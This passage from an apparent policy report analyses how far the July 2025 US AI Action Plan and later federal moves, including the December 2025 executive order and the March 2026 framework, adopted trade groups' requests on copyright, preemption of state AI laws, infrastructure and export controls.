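The July 2025 plan did not address copyrighted training data. ABC Audio's *Trump administration’s new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) reported that when ABC News asked why, a senior official said the question was before the courts and beyond the scope of executive action, and added, "Fair use is the law of the land." The remark is true but doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides accept fair use and disagree about whether training qualifies. An analysis from Georgetown Law called the omission a "surprising snub" to the AI industry. The Association of American Publishers at first welcomed parts of the plan, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025).

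Trump then said at the launch that nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for "every single article, book or anything else", and that doing so "isn't doable". His remarks had no legal force, but CCIA and Chamber of Progress both cited them that October in their responses to a new OSTP request for comments, as Complete Music Update reported. CCIA cited them again in its 2026 paper.

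In its October response, addressed to OSTP director Michael Kratsios, Chamber of Progress estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion under the Copyright Act and called this "an existential risk", according to Dayen. The figure is best understood as a ceiling, equal to $150,000 for each of ten million infringed works. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 a work, the total for the same number of works would be $7.5 billion.

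Chamber of Progress asked Trump for an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce departments to take part in AI copyright cases. Government lawyers would support developers on fair use, challenge the certification of large classes of plaintiffs and oppose "heavily compounded" damages, as quoted by Bloomberg Law. If that failed, the group wanted the White House to draft a bill limiting damages for Congress to consider in 2026. None of BSA's or CCIA's known requests from March went this far. A limit on damages would reduce what developers owed if the courts decided that training was not fair use.

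Chamber of Progress argued that the threat of enormous damages pushes companies to settle before courts can clarify the law. The Anthropic case only partly fits this description, because Alsup had already ruled in Anthropic's favour on training and the remaining claims were about piracy. The writer Cory Doctorow, who agrees with developers that analysing works is lawful, told Dayen that the group was "trying to conflate" the two issues. Pedigo (2025), in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech*, objected on behalf of online publishers that the group wanted the White House to declare all AI training lawful. That overstates the request as Bloomberg Law describes it, since judges would still have decided the cases.

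Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, reports that most of the groups that answered OSTP that autumn, on both sides of the dispute, preferred to leave fair use to the courts. The White House took the same position in the legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026. According to Jones Day, the administration said it regarded training as fair use but would let judges decide, and it wanted Congress to do the same. Jones Day's summary of the framework includes no limit on damages.

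The framework suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without breaking antitrust law. Collective deals could answer part of CCIA's objection about scale, because a developer could license many works at once. But the White House also said, as quoted by Law360, that any such law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", so a developer confident of its fair use defence could decline to negotiate.

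## How much did the July 2025 plan and later policy adopt?

In the AI Action Plan, the White House adopted much of what the trade groups wanted on data centres, open models, worker training and government purchasing, but not preemption. CCIA had asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. The White House instead told agencies to consider limiting some AI grants to states with burdensome rules. President Trump went further in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a preemption law. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

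### The plan and the requests

The table covers the main known requests of five of the groups, except those on copyright, which the plan left out. The description of the plan is based on the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Chamber of Progress also answered the RFI. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) lists its response among 45 that it examines closely, but a search found no copy, so the group is not in the table.

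| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws on frontier models | CCIA | Possible limits on AI grants to states with burdensome rules | Absent |
| National privacy law overriding state laws | NetChoice | Nothing | Absent |
| One harmonised standard for AI governance | BSA | National standards for particular fields, with nothing binding on states | Partly adopted |
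| Inventory of existing law, then risk-based filling of gaps | US Chamber | A search for federal rules to revise or repeal | Partly adopted |
| Settlement of antitrust cases; simpler merger filings | NetChoice | Nothing on either | Absent |
| Faster building of AI infrastructure | NetChoice, CCIA | Environmental exemptions, quicker permits, federal land | Adopted |
| Support for open models | BSA, CCIA, US Chamber | A "supportive environment" for open models | Adopted |
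| More research funding and shared computing power | BSA, US Chamber | A new research strategy and a "lean" permanent research resource, with no sums | Partly adopted |
| Workforce training | BSA, ITI, US Chamber | Training grants, tax guidance, retraining pilots | Adopted |
| Faster procurement; better access to federal data | ITI | A shared purchasing system and secure access to restricted data | Adopted |
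| Balanced export controls | CCIA, US Chamber | New controls and stricter enforcement, alongside export promotion | Partly adopted |
| Digital trade and cross-border data flows | BSA, US Chamber | Nothing | Absent |

NetChoice got more of what it asked for than the table shows. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on data-centre permits that also revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141, the first item on NetChoice's list. Congress had already restored full expensing, another NetChoice request, in the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July.

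The White House refused none of these requests outright, though it came close on export controls. Carvão and colleagues record that the US Chamber supported targeted controls but warned OSTP that "excessively burdensome requirements" would put American companies at a disadvantage. The White House proposed new controls on components of chip-making equipment and said it would explore location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. It also planned to help companies sell complete American AI systems abroad. In May the Commerce Department had already dropped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to much of the world.

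The White House adopted only part of the US Chamber's proposed inventory of existing law. Under the July 2025 plan, OSTP would ask the public which federal rules hindered AI, and the Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The plan doesn't call for a similar review to find risks that existing law misses.

The White House also wanted a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review would extend to past orders and settlements. NetChoice had asked for a new review of inherited antitrust cases, but the FTC review would not cover the Google search case, which is a Justice Department case. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan point out in their IAPP analysis that changing an old FTC settlement is slow and involves the courts.

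### The funding condition, the moratorium and Colorado

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate rejected a much stronger measure. In May 2025 the House had passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because Senate rules keep provisions without a budgetary effect out of such bills. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

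The plan revived the idea of using federal funding to discourage state AI rules, and StateScoop headlined its story *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan*. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The White House added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not define "prudent" or "burdensome". It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's duties under the Communications Act of 1934. That act mainly covers telephone, radio and similar services, so it is a doubtful basis for overriding a law on hiring software. None of the six groups is known to have suggested a role for the FCC in March.

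Colorado's 2024 act shows how much weaker a funding condition is than preemption. If an employer in Denver uses software to screen job applicants, the act's duties apply to both the employer and the software's developer.

If Congress passed a preemptive statute covering automated decisions, the employer could rely on it in court, and the judge would have to set aside the Colorado duties. Those duties would not return unless Congress changed the statute. A statute limited to frontier models, as CCIA had requested, would probably leave the employer's duties in place.

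Under the House moratorium, the act would have remained law, but Colorado could not have enforced it against the employer until 2035. No new federal duty would have replaced it, though general civil rights law would still have applied.

The funding condition changes nothing for the employer. Colorado's attorney general could still enforce the act, and both companies would have to comply. The state might lose part of certain grants, and its legislators would have to decide whether the law was worth the money. Congress sets the terms of federal spending, so an agency can't attach whatever conditions it likes. The plan's instruction therefore applies only where it is "consistent with applicable law".

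*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, describes the condition as "functionally enacting federal preemption", but that is wrong for companies, which still have to obey state law. Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive were more accurate when they wrote that the plan left companies in a "challenging and uncertain compliance environment", because the states had the most far-reaching AI rules.

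Colorado legislators first postponed the start of the state's AI act from February to June 2026. They then repealed it and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Companies must comply with the new law from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as concerned less with the technology than with the results the technology produces.

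The AI developer xAI had sued over the old act in April, and enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Meanwhile, the attorney general was drafting detailed rules under the new law. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked him to revisit the draft, partly because it left them little time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed to the repeal, because businesses in Colorado had opposed the act since it passed.

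### Did the groups influence the plan?

Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber on 1 August 2025 that many core principles of its March letter were "reflected in the final plan". He listed four actions: the call for comments on federal rules, the work with agencies to revise those rules, the funding condition and the FTC review.

The call for comments resembles the inventory that the Chamber had requested. The plan ties the work on revising rules to Executive Order 14192, a general deregulation order that Trump signed on 31 January 2025, six weeks before the Chamber wrote. The funding condition looks more like Cruz's version of the moratorium than like anything the Chamber is known to have proposed in March. Vice President Vance had already expressed the general preference for light rules on 11 February, when he warned against excessive regulation in a speech in Paris. Richards cited Vance's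 remarks as consistent with the Chamber's view, and the plan's introduction cites the same speech.

Other trade groups made narrower claims. In its statement on the day the plan came out, CCIA (2025) said the plan included "several" of the group's goals, and its counsel Josh Landau named infrastructure, exports, open-source models and security. BSA's *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025) said the plan advanced "key BSA recommendations" on AI talent. It also welcomed the sections on infrastructure, technical standards and procurement, but did not mention state laws.

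When the plan matched a request, several organisations had usually made that request. Google and the US Chamber both wanted more resources for export-control enforcement, according to American Action Forum. Carvão and colleagues show that OpenAI, Google and the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst all asked for preemption of state AI laws. Thierer of the R Street Institute had been arguing against such laws since before the RFI. Under the RFI, officials could reuse a proposal without attribution, so the lack of credit to a group in the plan is not evidence that they ignored it.

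Researchers have compared the comments with the plan more systematically, but none of the comparisons isolates the six trade groups:

- Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan compared the plan with trends in the comments from organisations. They found that it reflected common requests on AI education, infrastructure and public-private collaboration. It left out three common priorities: copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. They did not publish a count for each theme.
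- Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. The method detects shared subjects, so a comment for export controls and a comment against them could look alike.
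- Dinesh compared the plan's 30 policy goals with comments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. He looked for similar proposals and wording but gave no overall score.

Carvão and colleagues finished their study in June 2025, before the July plan, so it measures only what respondents wanted. They used a language model to classify all the published responses by type of sender and attitude to AI. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They counted trade associations as civil society, along with individuals and charities, so their totals can't show how far the trade groups agreed with the companies that fund them.

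Dinesh found the best evidence of direct influence, which concerns requests from individual companies. OpenAI asked for categorical exclusions, which exempt a type of project from detailed environmental review, and the plan calls for new ones for data centres. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers building in wetlands and other waters, and the White House said it would explore such a permit. A match this specific is harder to explain by a shared dislike of regulation, though officials could have heard the idea outside the comments, including in meetings with the same companies.

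Some of Dinesh's other arguments are weaker. He argues that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider every relevant comment, but that duty applies when an agency makes binding rules, and the plan was only advice. He also credits Meta with the section on open models because no other company in his sample discussed them. But IBM, BSA, CCIA and the US Chamber, which were outside his sample, all supported open models or open-source AI in March.

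In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests. They repeat a warning from earlier research that even if a rule matches one group's preferences, that does not by itself prove regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. So even if the plan had named the US Chamber's letter, that would not have proved that the letter changed anything.

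The trade groups' known requests were mostly broad, and the administration already agreed with many of them. The groups may still have had some influence by showing officials that a policy had wide business support, or by reinforcing member companies' own filings. But Richards's claim is best read as a statement that the Chamber and the White House agreed.

### Preemption after the plan

Richards also called for an "AI learning period" to give Congress time to write a targeted law and avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Chamber's March letter is not known to have included this request. The learning period would amount to a moratorium if states could not enforce their AI laws during it.

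OSTP issued the promised call for comments in September 2025, with responses due in late October. The call covered federal rules, so it was poorly suited to complaints about state laws. CCIA and Chamber of Progress used it to argue for their position on copyright.

In November, Republicans in Congress tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

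Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It turned several of the plan's suggestions into instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify state laws that it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some of their remaining federal broadband money.
- The FCC was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
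- The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force models to give false answers. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal mentioned the same law in July 2026, two months after its repeal.

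The order did not displace any state law by itself. The task force still had to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, Mills reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

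Trump's order also called for a draft law, and the White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while letting states keep their general laws, including those that protect children. It recommended relying on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. This went beyond CCIA's request of a year earlier, and it fits the sectoral approach NetChoice had supported. Hedger's praise for the proposal and BSA's guidance on "preemption with precision" were more explicit about state AI laws than anything NetChoice or BSA is known to have told OSTP in March 2025.

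In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). States would lose some power, but for a much shorter time than under the 2025 moratorium, and the federal government would take on a defined role. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

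By September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick route to a law. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. A bill that blocks state laws without replacing them will probably be harder to pass than in 2025, when even a Republican Senate rejected one.

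By late 2026, the heads of some AI companies wanted more federal regulation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed his call in September for a slowdown, but that was not an endorsement of the proposed law. OpenAI and Google each belonged to at least one of the six trade groups in 2025. A search found no statement from any of the six supporting Amodei's proposal or similar binding rules, so there is no evidence that the groups had changed position.
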